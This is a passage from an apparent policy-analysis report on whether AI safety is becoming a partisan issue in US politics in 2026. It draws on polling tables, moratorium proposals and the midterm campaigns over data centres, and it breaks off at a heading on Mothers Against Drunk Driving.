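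In New Mexico, for example, local Democrats moved toward a pause within months. In July, legislators told Representative Micaela Lara Cadena that her proposed moratorium was "dead on arrival". By December the incoming governor, Deb Haaland, and Nathan Small, who chairs the state House's appropriations committee, both supported a pause, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Small had been an early backer of Project Jupiter, a complex for Oracle and OpenAI. Lara Cadena suspects that these new supporters want to weaken the rules that follow the pause, while Small says he is responding to constituents' concerns about electricity prices and water. Republican state senators are drafting their own proposals.

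On 11 November 2026 Hawley became the first Republican senator to call for a national moratorium. His post, reprinted on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*, listed it among five tasks for Senate Republicans before they lose their majority. The others included ending public funding for Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions among other services, and suspending the federal tax on petrol. Presenting a demand associated with Sanders as part of a conservative programme may make it easier for Republican voters to accept.

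He and Sanders want different things, though. The table compares several proposals, as described by Lacalle, VoteWiser, KRWG, Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) and UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*.

| Politician | Proposed pause | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders (independent) and Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | National | A comprehensive federal law, including rules for safe AI |
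| Hawley (Republican) | National | A federal law guaranteeing that data centres will not raise people's rates |
| Senator Raphael Warnock (Democrat) | Georgia | For each project, proof that it won't raise bills, pollute or rely on secret agreements |
| Haaland (Democrat) | New Mexico | New state rules for large data centres |
| Gina Hinojosa, governor-elect (Democrat) | Texas | New safeguards for residents |

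Only the first proposal would delay construction until there are rules on AI itself. Congress could satisfy Hawley by protecting electricity customers, without requiring any safety tests. Even Trump might accept some of that protection. A bill by Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, would have made technology companies pay for the power generation their data centres need. It failed in the Senate, but Trump said he would have signed it.

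### Whether a divided party polarizes more slowly

Joe Allen, an AI critic who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that people look to politicians for signals about what to think. He argued that Republicans such as Blackburn and Greene counter Trump's message that technology executives will bring a golden age. If he is right, their dissent lets Republican voters distrust AI companies without feeling disloyal to their party.

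Axios' *Behind the Curtain* argued the opposite in late 2025. It said Trump's opinions are in practice the party's position, which makes Republicans "the AI party" whatever Bannon or Hawley say. Trump reaches far more people than any senator, and in the experiments on party cues, many Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told he held.

Both arguments can be partly right, because a small minority of dissenters can noticeably narrow the gap between the parties' attentive voters but can't close it. In the earlier invented example about compulsory safety tests, that gap was 46 points when Republican leaders all opposed the tests and 23 when they divided evenly. If Trump and his allies instead supply eight of every ten Republican messages, all against the tests, and dissenters supply the other two in favour, support among attentive Republicans settles at 45 per cent and the gap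 is 37 points.

The partisan gap on climate change widened under George W. Bush even though Republican leaders were sending mixed signals, so mixed signals alone may not prevent a similar gap on AI. But dissenting Republicans have gone further on AI. They have twice helped defeat limits that the administration wanted on state laws, and some have used their powers as governors to slow construction.

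Most of that resistance concerned state authority, children and electricity bills. Far fewer prominent Republicans have contradicted Trump on catastrophic risk, so polarization could begin with that issue while the parties still cooperate on other AI laws. Some dissenters are also leaving office. Greene left Congress in January 2026, and DeSantis's term as governor ends in January 2027.

A president can also win support for safety rules, and the accord Trump signed does not rule out legislation. If a serious accident led him to back compulsory audits, many of his voters might do the same.

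## Whether concern about AI is shared by both parties and stable

President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, yet many Republican voters worry about AI. Some advocates see this as a reason not to fear a mass campaign. They argue that majorities in both parties worry about AI because of experiences and values that cross party lines, so the worry should survive even if party leaders take opposite sides. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a truck driver in rural Minnesota imagines self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway at all hours. He can see that these trucks could replace him without hearing it from a party leader.

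Political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst have found evidence that both parties share concern about AI. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports a national poll from April 2025 in which 60 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. In the same poll, 66 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans supported strict government regulation. The researchers had expected a clearer divide because the parties usually disagree about regulating business. After they controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age, party made no significant difference to people's views on regulation.

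That last result is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers held ideology constant. Most American conservatives are Republicans, so much of any difference between the parties will show up as a difference between conservatives and liberals. A Republican senator has to answer to actual Republican voters, who were 12 points less likely than Democrats to want strict regulation.

The advocates claim that the partisan gap in concern about AI is small and that it will stay small. A single good poll can test the first claim, but testing the second requires asking the same question over several years, ideally including a time when party leaders openly disagreed.

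### Polls taken in 2026

In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered US voters that ended on 3 March, 46 per cent had a negative view of AI and 26 per cent a positive one, according to Angelo (2026), in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*.

The table compares the parties on more specific questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the Pew Research Center figures. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers the poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) covers Politico's. The Los Angeles Times article describes a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) surveyed only Georgia. An asterisk marks the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) because the institute campaigns for AI regulation.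 The Gallup and NBC rows repeat figures given earlier.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | AI will have a negative impact on society over 20 years | 43% | 37% | 6 points |
| Gallup, March | Adults | Worry a great deal about data centres' environmental effects | Over 50% | At most 38% | More than 12 points |
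| AI Policy Institute*, 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | Congress should address the serious risk of losing control of AI | 87% | 82% | 5 points |
| AI Policy Institute*, 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | Prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation | 73% | 56% | 17 points |
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, by 2024 vote | Pause AI development to reduce the risks | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
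| AP-NORC, published in October | Adults | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 points |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, October | Adults | High risk of human extinction from AI's growth | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, October | Adults | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 points |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 7–15 October | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | The government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | 82% | 61% | 21 points |
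| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 7–15 October | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Oppose building more data centres for AI | 79% | 47% | 32 points |
| NBC News exit poll, November | Voters | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in my vote | 65% | 39% | 26 points |

Democrats are more worried than Republicans in every row, but the polls define the parties differently. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, the AI Policy Institute doesn't, and Politico grouped people by whether they had voted for Harris or Trump. Pew's 6-point gap has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it is probably real, but the 5-point gap on losing control comes from only about 350 people in each party and could be due to chance.

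The gap between the parties is therefore small only on some questions. Large majorities in both parties want people to stay in control of AI, and most Republicans want more regulation. But only about half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and fewer than half think it is bad for society.

### Which questions divide the parties

Comparing questions within one poll avoids differences between pollsters. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, majorities in both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and eliminate many jobs. Sixty-eight per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. The gap widened to 30 points on economic inequality, where 66 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk. Many respondents could answer the inequality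 question from a party position they already held, because Democrats have campaigned against inequality for decades.

Extinction divides the parties less than inequality does, but fewer people in either party consider it likely. The results depend heavily on the wording of the question. Politico offered several levels of risk, and Blaze Media reports that 17 per cent of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk, the totals were 61 per cent of Trump voters and 72 per cent of Harris voters. Someone who sees a moderate risk of extinction in one poll may decline to call it a high risk in another, so "most Republicans think AI could destroy humanity" and "three quarters of Republicans don't see a high risk of extinction" can both be accurate.

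The partisan gap also depends on the proposed remedy. The AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between no regulation and mandatory guardrails, such as measures to stop models from helping with biological weapons or escaping human control. Guardrails were the choice of 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans. When the alternative to no regulation was a temporary ban on more powerful systems, support was 21 points lower among Republicans and 9 points lower among Democrats. Calls for a ban are therefore more likely than calls for guardrails to provoke solution aversion among Republicans.

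In May, only 13 per cent of Trump voters said the federal government should stay out of regulating AI, while about three quarters wanted strict rules or broad principles, according to *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026). That majority may be less united than it looks, because a company could probably satisfy a broad principle without changing much.

Support for safety testing may also depend on which president's administration runs it. The AI Policy Institute told respondents that the federal government was already working with AI companies to test their most advanced models for national security risks. Sixty-five per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats supported this, the reverse of the usual pattern. An executive order that White House officials were considering got almost equal support, at 66 and 64 per cent. But when the institute asked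 whether reviews should be voluntary or required, without mentioning the White House, 70 per cent of Democrats and 62 per cent of Republicans chose required reviews. Republicans may like testing better when Trump's administration does it, but the questions also differed in other ways, including their emphasis on national security, so the comparison is only weak evidence of a party cue.

In Georgia, the widest partisan gap is over data centres, but not every poll finds a wide gap on this issue. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites AP findings that about 60 per cent of people, regardless of party, supported limits on new data centres. Voters can want limits without opposing construction altogether. A Georgia Democrat told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that he supported data centres if regulation protected the community, and a Republican called them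 "necessary evils" that somebody had to police.

The same AP reporting shows a larger divide over the environment. About two thirds of Democrats and about 4 in 10 Republicans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects. The Democratic share was up from about half in 2025. An advocate who talks about electricity bills and local water supplies may therefore reach Republicans who would ignore an argument about the environment.

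### Slowing down if China might lead

Republican leaders' main argument against slowing AI development is that China would gain. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a September Politico poll on this trade-off. In the poll, 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk. Trump voters in particular put weight on keeping America's lead.

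The same poll found Trump voters almost evenly divided on a pause to reduce AI's risks, with 44 per cent in favour and 40 per cent wanting development to continue. Harris voters favoured a pause by 58 per cent to 28. If 3 in every 100 Trump voters switched from supporting a pause to opposing one, opponents would outnumber supporters in that group. An advertisement that presented a pause as a gift to China might persuade that many.

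People are much more cautious when they aren't told the possible downsides of caution. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development that managed the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Majorities in every group chose caution, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose speed. Unlike Politico's question, the careful option, as Fox News describes it, contained no warning that America might fall behind.

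Asking people to rate goals separately also hides the trade-off between them. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and somewhat fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Republicans rated competition higher than Democrats did. Respondents could rate both goals highly without having to choose between them.

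Many Republicans support some AI safety measures despite the rivalry with China. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries. The poll also found that 49 per cent of Republicans and 55 per cent of Democrats wanted the United States to develop shared safety standards with other countries, even though the question warned that China might continue without restrictions. A campaign for export controls or an international agreement could therefore appeal to concern about China, while a campaign for an American pause would have to overcome it.

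### Pew's question since 2021

Pew has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned. The totals come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), and most of the party figures come from Pew Research Center. The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate based on Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), which puts the Republican share about 15 points above the Democratic share that year.

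| Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | About 46% | About 15 points, with Republicans higher |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% | 13 points, with Republicans higher |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% | 1 point |

The total was 52 per cent again in June 2026, so it has barely changed since 2023. Opinion within each party changed more. Between 2023 and 2025, concern fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 5 points among Democrats, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the total.

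The 2026 polls suggest that Democrats have overtaken Republicans in concern about AI, so the equal result in 2025, which advocates often cite as proof of agreement between the parties, may have been temporary. Pew itself found in February 2026 that Democrats were 6 points more likely to expect AI to harm society. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that in April 53 per cent of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 61 per cent of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. Neither survey repeated the question about concern and excitement, and McClain and Park break down the June 2026 answers by age rather than party.

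The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in January 2025, between the last two rows of the table. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that answers to other Pew questions changed in the same direction. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figure had fallen to 61 per cent among Republicans and risen to 74 per cent among Democrats, making Democrats the less confident party by a similar margin. On confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, the parties differed by 1 point in 2024. Two years later, Democrats were 12 points more distrustful than Republicans.

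Views of government changed quickly. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54 per cent of Democrats and 33 per cent of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. Voters commonly trust government more when their own party runs it, so this needn't reflect a change in how dangerous they think AI is. A Democrat could want strict rules throughout but doubt that Trump's officials would write them well.

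The change of president is harder to connect with concern about AI itself. Two years separate Pew's 2023 and 2025 figures, so Republicans' concern could have begun falling before the election. Republicans may also have grown used to chatbots. McClain and Park report that the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56 to 47 per cent. Because young adults lean Democratic, these changes could also widen the partisan gap without anyone following a party leader.

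Still, the three Pew series all moved in the same direction, and so did other polls. Republicans' support for developing AI overtook Democrats' in the month after the 2024 election. Fox News found that the share of voters extremely or very worried about AI rose by 7 points in the two years to December 2025, and by 10 points among Democrats. In May 2026, 44 per cent of Republicans and 35 per cent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, according to The Washington Times (2026). These shifts probably had something to do with who was president.

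### Before and after the "hoax" posts

Politico interviewed people from 13 to 15 September and Trump posted on the 14th, so some respondents answered before his posts and others after. Comparing Trump voters interviewed on the first and last days might reveal an immediate effect, but only a large one, because there were roughly 700 interviews a day and fewer than half were with Trump voters.

Surveys taken further apart in time show wider gaps between the parties after the posts. Democrats were more worried than Republicans each time. The table pairs the closest available questions. Its earlier figure on regulation comes from *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), a report for Navigator, a polling project run by progressive strategists.

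| Subject | Before the posts | Gap | After the posts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's future | University of Massachusetts, April 2025: AI will threaten it | 7 points | ABC, Post and Ipsos: high risk of extinction | 16 points |
| Society | Pew, February 2026: negative impact | 6 points | ABC, Post and Ipsos: bad for society | 16 points |
| Regulation | Navigator, December 2025: there should be more | 4 points | Atlanta Journal-Constitution: government should do more | 21 points |

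We would expect this pattern if Republicans had followed Trump, but none of the pairs uses the same question twice. Pew let people say that AI's effects on society would be equally good and bad, or that they weren't sure. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, almost everyone chose either good or bad. Among Pew's respondents who took a side, 75 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans expected harm, which makes the earlier gap 9 points instead of 6. The comparison on regulation is worse, because it compares a national poll with a poll of Georgia and the later question mentioned companies regulating themselves.

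Amodei's essay, the White House accord and the campaign arguments over data centres all came within a few weeks of the posts and could also have widened the gap. The Fox News figures from April suggest that the parties were separating months earlier. Democrats may also have moved more than Republicans, either in response to the warnings or because Trump had dismissed them. The second reaction would resemble the one Nicholson found to endorsements from an opposing candidate.

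To isolate the effect of the posts, a pollster would need to ask the same people the same question before and after 14 September, and also ask whether they had heard what Trump said. Even then, some Republicans might give the answer that supports Trump without having changed their minds about AI.

### How firmly voters hold these views

The small gap between the parties on AI in 2025 is weak evidence about the future, because voters have agreed this closely on an issue before and later divided by party. In 1997 the parties were also just 1 point apart on whether global warming had begun, but the gap grew to 11 points in 2001 and 35 in 2008. The 2026 gaps on extinction, AI's effect on society and regulation in Georgia all fall between those last two figures, though the questions are too different to place AI at a particular year on the climate timeline.

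Republican support for some AI safeguards starts from a higher level, though. Between 1997 and 2026, the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun fell by two fifths. If support for AI safeguards fell in the same proportion, the share of Georgia's Republicans who want more AI regulation would drop from 61 to about 36 per cent, and the share of Republicans who want Congress to address loss of control would drop from 82 to about 49 per cent. Even after a split as bad as the one over climate, a politician who wanted to address loss of control might still have the support of about half the party's voters.

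It is unclear how firm those high figures are. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 83 per cent of Republicans agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Only 18 per cent preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to guardrails, although the ban would also have lasted until research showed that such systems were safe. Many people evidently liked the principle but didn't want the law closest to it. The first question also included no argument against the idea, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they haven't heard the case against it.

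Opinion on data centres shows how quickly people can form a view. In December 2025, Russell and colleagues found that 36 per cent of voters would support a data centre in their own community, 32 per cent would oppose it and 32 per cent were unsure. By October 2026, about two thirds of Americans opposed new data centres in the country, and an even larger share opposed them locally. The change went against Trump's position, which suggests that bills, noise and neighbours' complaints can influence people more than a leader's position does. Its speed also means that majorities in AI polls can form within a year and perhaps disappear as quickly.

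Personal experience protects concern about AI from party influence less than the advocates suppose. According to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 53 per cent of voters said in January 2026 that AI hadn't made much difference to their lives, so most worry about AI must come from what people have read, heard or imagined. Even judgements of personal experience differ by party. In the October poll, 57 per cent of Republicans said AI was good for them personally, while 55 per cent of Democrats said it was bad for them. Many Danish voters followed their party even when they had direct experience of the welfare benefits in question.

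Shared values may offer more protection. Keeping people in control of machines and protecting workers have majority support in both parties, and neither party could easily campaign against them. Distrust of technology companies is also widespread. In a December 2025 poll for Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, 81 per cent of Democrats and 74 per cent of Republicans said these companies had too much influence over AI policy, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). A Republican leader who opposed safety rules on the companies' behalf would have to overcome that distrust.

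All of these figures are less reliable as forecasts because few voters ranked AI among their top issues in December 2025. Most therefore had little reason to find out where their party's leaders stood. Zaller's model suggests that voters may agree across party lines only because the dispute hasn't reached them yet, and a mass campaign would help it reach them. The gap in the November exit poll also gives Democratic politicians more reason than Republican ones to take up the subject.

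General worry about AI will probably remain common in both parties, especially about jobs and human control. Support for particular laws seems much less stable. Support for a pause seems the least stable, because Trump voters were almost evenly divided over it and opponents can cite China as a reason against it. A Republican can keep believing that people must control AI and still accept Trump's view that the companies should ensure this themselves.

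## Whether either party came to own AI in the 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, after many of their candidates campaigned against data centres and technology companies. Those campaigns could have led voters to start seeing AI, and AI safety with it, as a Democratic issue. So far there is little sign that voters trust either party on AI.

### Which party voters trusted

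A lead in one poll isn't ownership, because ownership has to last. A party that is popular for other reasons also leads on most subjects, so a better measure subtracts its general lead:

*relative lead = lead on AI − average lead on other issues*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Democrats lead by 6 points on AI and by 8 on other issues. Their relative lead on AI is −2, so AI is a slightly weak issue for them. If they led by 6 points on AI but trailed by 4 on other issues, their relative lead would be 10, which would suggest they owned the issue if it appeared consistently across polls.

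Polls taken before the vote disagreed about which party was ahead on AI. A New York Times and Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, calls AI the only subject in that poll with good news for Republicans. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a clear Democratic advantage later the same month. The CNBC figures in the table come from UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*.

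| Poll | Sample | Subject | Which party voters trusted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times and Siena, early September | 1,503 likely voters | AI or data centres (reports differ) | Republicans 42%, Democrats 40% |
| Rasmussen, 16–17 and 20 September | 1,074 likely voters | AI | Democrats, by a "significant" margin |
| AP-NORC, October | Adults | AI | Neither party 39% |
| CNBC, 14–18 October | 1,000 registered voters | Expansion of data centres | Democrats 32%, Republicans 24%, neither 27% |
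| CNN exit poll, November | Voters | AI | Neither party 43% |

The Republican edge in September could be due to chance. With 1,503 respondents, a 2-point lead has a margin of error of about 4.6 points, so the true figure could be anything from a 7-point Republican lead to a 3-point Democratic one. But Republicans were doing badly on other subjects in the same poll, so their lead relative to their standing on those subjects was probably larger than 2 points. Rothschild reports that the question was about AI, while TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that it was about data centres.

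The New York Times and Siena finished interviewing before President Trump called AI risk a hoax on 14 September, and Rasmussen started two days later. His posts may have erased the Republicans' edge, but differences in the two polls' samples and questions could also explain the change. Rasmussen was also reporting a Democratic lead on national security, which Republicans have traditionally owned, so its AI result may reflect a good month for Democrats in general.

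The polls also differed in how many people chose either party. In the New York Times and Siena poll, 82 per cent chose one, compared with 56 per cent in CNBC's, where 27 per cent chose neither. People without an opinion on AI will probably name the party they usually vote for if a pollster presses them, which makes both parties look more trusted than they are.

CNN's exit poll is the strongest evidence that Democrats did not come to own AI as an issue. Roughly half of the people who voted for a Democratic House candidate thought neither party could handle AI better, according to Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*. Voters usually trust their own party, so this is an unusually weak result for the winning side. Part of the distrust had nothing to do with AI, since just over half of all voters viewed the Democratic Party unfavourably (CBS News, 2026).

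### Whether AI changed votes

In CNN's poll, 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and these voters backed Democratic House candidates by about 66 per cent to 31. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report the same 23 per cent from NBC, and another 33 per cent who called the subject a major factor. The two networks probably published results from the same interviews, so NBC's figure doesn't independently confirm CNN's.

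Far fewer people put AI first. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, cites an October poll in which less than 1 per cent of the electorate considered AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Voters in a Gallup poll ranked the subject tenth of eleven, ahead only of climate change. The exit poll let people call as many issues crucial as they liked. Among Democratic House voters, 62 per cent called corruption crucial and 59 per cent the cost of living, so at least 21 per cent chose both.

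A voter's party may also determine which issues she calls crucial. Someone who had already decided to vote against Trump could name data centres because he kept defending them. Lenz found that in earlier campaigns, people more often adjusted their policy views to fit their candidate than chose a candidate who fit their views.

Out of every 100 voters, about 15 called AI and data centres crucial and voted Democratic. If a tenth of those 15 would otherwise have voted Republican, the issue moved 1.5 votes to the Democrats and added 3 points to their margin. If all 15 would have voted Democratic anyway, the issue added nothing. The exit poll would look the same in both cases. It also can't separate concern about AI from concern about data centres, since one question covered both.

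Two other surveys come closer to showing an effect. In a YouGov and Economist poll released on 12 October, 61 per cent of people living within about a mile of a data centre planned to vote Democratic, up from 54 per cent in May. The national share rose from 53 to 55 per cent, according to Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026), so the shift was 5 points larger near data centres. But few people live that close to one. If each survey had included 150 of them, a number made up for illustration, the 7-point rise would have a margin of error of about 11 points. New data centres also opened or started construction between the two surveys, so the surveys may have covered different kinds of places.

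The other survey, which the researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), polled 1,000 adults in August. Opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates for Congress, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. That is better evidence than the exit poll's simple split, but two Republicans with the same ideology can still differ in how much they dislike Trump, which could affect both their vote and their view of data centres. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans who voted in November opposed having a data centre in their community, but they still mostly voted Republican.

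Most analysts rank other causes of the Republican defeat above AI. Boak, Yoo and Lodhi (2026), in *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, emphasise inflation, corruption and exhaustion with Trump. About two thirds of voters in their poll said his policies had made the economy worse, and about 8 in 10 of those, or some 53 of every 100 voters, voted Democratic. Party loyalty also shapes opinions of the economy, however. CBS News adds tariffs, immigration enforcement and the war with Iran. The conservative website Hot Air also ranks petrol prices and fatigue with Trump above AI, but says opposition to data centres may have affected who voted.

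Young voters had grown more wary of AI, but that may not explain their swing toward Democrats. About 7 in 10 voters under 30 backed Democratic House candidates, after splitting almost evenly between Trump and Harris in 2024, according to WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026). About 6 in 10 of them said opposition to Trump was one reason for their vote, and they made up only about a tenth of the electorate.

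### How the candidates campaigned

Democrats campaigned on data centres most where companies were building many of them. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium and defeated Governor Greg Abbott. In the Texas Senate race, James Talarico used his last advertisements to attack his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, for saying the state had plenty of room for data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's supporters attacked Senator Jon Husted for voting for data centre tax breaks. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned that the issue was an "anchor" around Husted's neck.

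Some Republicans, including Paxton, changed their position before the vote. Abbott, who had wanted Texas to be the centre of AI development, paused permits, but the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and Hinojosa said the pause existed "in name only". A Republican candidate for governor of Alabama dismissed fears about data centres in July but was campaigning for strict regulation by October. Trump made these changes harder to believe by saying that towns without data centres would be "backwards and poor".

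Abbott, Paxton and Husted all lost, but we can't tell from their defeats how voters judged a late change of position. Husted had proposed making technology companies pay for their own power, and Texas voters were also angry about inflation. Brad Carson of Public First told Miller and colleagues that a Republican senator's defeat in South Carolina showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". One race isn't enough to establish that, especially in a year when Democrats also gained Senate seats in Kansas and Iowa.

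Some groups tried to make AI policy itself an election issue. Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation, ran advertisements about the AI positions of both Republicans and Democrats in four states. A Democratic group called Tomorrow Together attacked only Republicans, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Attacking only one party would do more to make AI a partisan issue.

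Talking Points Memo reports that voters also approved 40 of 41 local measures to limit data centre construction, in states as different as California and North Dakota. The Cato Institute points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. Some measures were bans or moratoriums, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. The count includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage. Opponents choose where to seek a vote, so the results don't represent the whole country.

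Still, these measures are better evidence of policy opinion than votes for Congress, because people could reject a data centre and still vote for their own party's candidates. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 55 per cent of Republicans, 76 per cent of independents and 85 per cent of Democrats opposed a data centre in their community, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

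### Electricity bills and extinction

Most opposition to data centres was about their local effects. The table lists the main reasons people gave in the August survey and in the New York Times and Siena poll.

| Reason | August survey | September poll |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, including water | 28% | 32% |
| Quality of life, or effects on the community | 15% | 21% |
| Distrust or dislike of AI | 13% | 18% |
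| Electricity and other utility costs | 10% | Not a separate category |
| Regulation of AI | Not a separate category | 10% |
| Local economy and jobs | Not a separate category | 9% |

In CNN's poll, 88 per cent of Democratic House voters opposed a local data centre and 65 per cent thought AI would mostly hurt society, so at least 23 per cent opposed the data centre without thinking AI would mostly do harm. Even people who distrusted AI may have been thinking of deepfakes or lost jobs rather than a catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that data centres stand for several fears at once, including job loss, energy prices and corruption by technology companies.

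Winning candidates spoke much more about corporate power than about catastrophic risk. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech in Midterm Victory Speeches* (Hendrix, 2026) collects passages that mostly concern data centres, Musk and large technology companies. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia mentioned AI safety briefly. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned human extinction, but in an attack on technology executives who dig bunkers while warning about their own products. Hendrix chose speeches that mentioned technology, so the collection overstates how much attention the subject received that night.

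Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat, is the clearest exception. He called AI the most important issue of the election and proposed banning superintelligence, though he too linked AI to jobs and the cost of living. Voters elsewhere may have cared about advanced AI without hearing much about it from candidates. In CNBC's October poll, 52 per cent wanted to pause its development until Congress passed safety rules, while 32 per cent preferred to continue to avoid falling behind China. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that her party's message about beating China had failed in places where it needed to work.

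### Whether Democrats had the issue to themselves

Rogé Karma argues in The Atlantic, as quoted by Hot Air, that Trump gave Democrats "exclusive political use of the AI backlash". This is roughly true of the national campaign, because Trump defended data centres so prominently that other Republicans struggled to separate themselves from him. It's less true of individual races, as the changes in Texas and Alabama show.

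Republicans continued to contest the issue after the vote, with Josh Hawley calling for a national data centre moratorium eight days later. Republicans still control the Texas Senate, and Hot Air expects that the size of their losses may make them willing to negotiate over data centres. But Trump took the opposite position, threatening companies that build abroad instead of in the United States. As long as he opposes restrictions, Democrats can keep presenting themselves as the party that stands up to the industry, though this will be harder in states where Republican officials support the same limits.

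Karma also says that Democrats have no plan and don't agree on what problem to solve. Their candidates wanted to make data centres pay for grid improvements, let local people approve projects, end tax breaks or stop construction. On AI itself, some worried mainly about jobs and others about deepfakes or children's attachment to chatbots. Karma's claim overstates the confusion in the states, since Governor Kathy Hochul claimed credit for New York's moratorium on large new data centres, and Governor JB Pritzker claimed credit for strict AI rules in Illinois.

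A party can own an issue despite internal disagreement, because voters rarely study its bills. Democrats could gain a reputation for commitment on AI just by using their new majorities to hold hearings and confront technology executives. A reputation for competence would be harder to earn, because half of their own voters don't yet consider them competent on the issue. Pollsters could learn more once Democrats lose their general popularity, because anger at Trump would not easily explain any lead the party still had on AI.

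## Mass movements that kept support in both parties

Several large American movements have won laws with votes from both parties. Campaigns over drunk driving, disability, alcohol and AIDS kept support from both parties for about twenty years or more. The environmental movement and the campaign to freeze nuclear weapons also began with wide support, but the parties later divided over both. Comparing the six shows what might keep a mass campaign for AI safety from becoming partisan.

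### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

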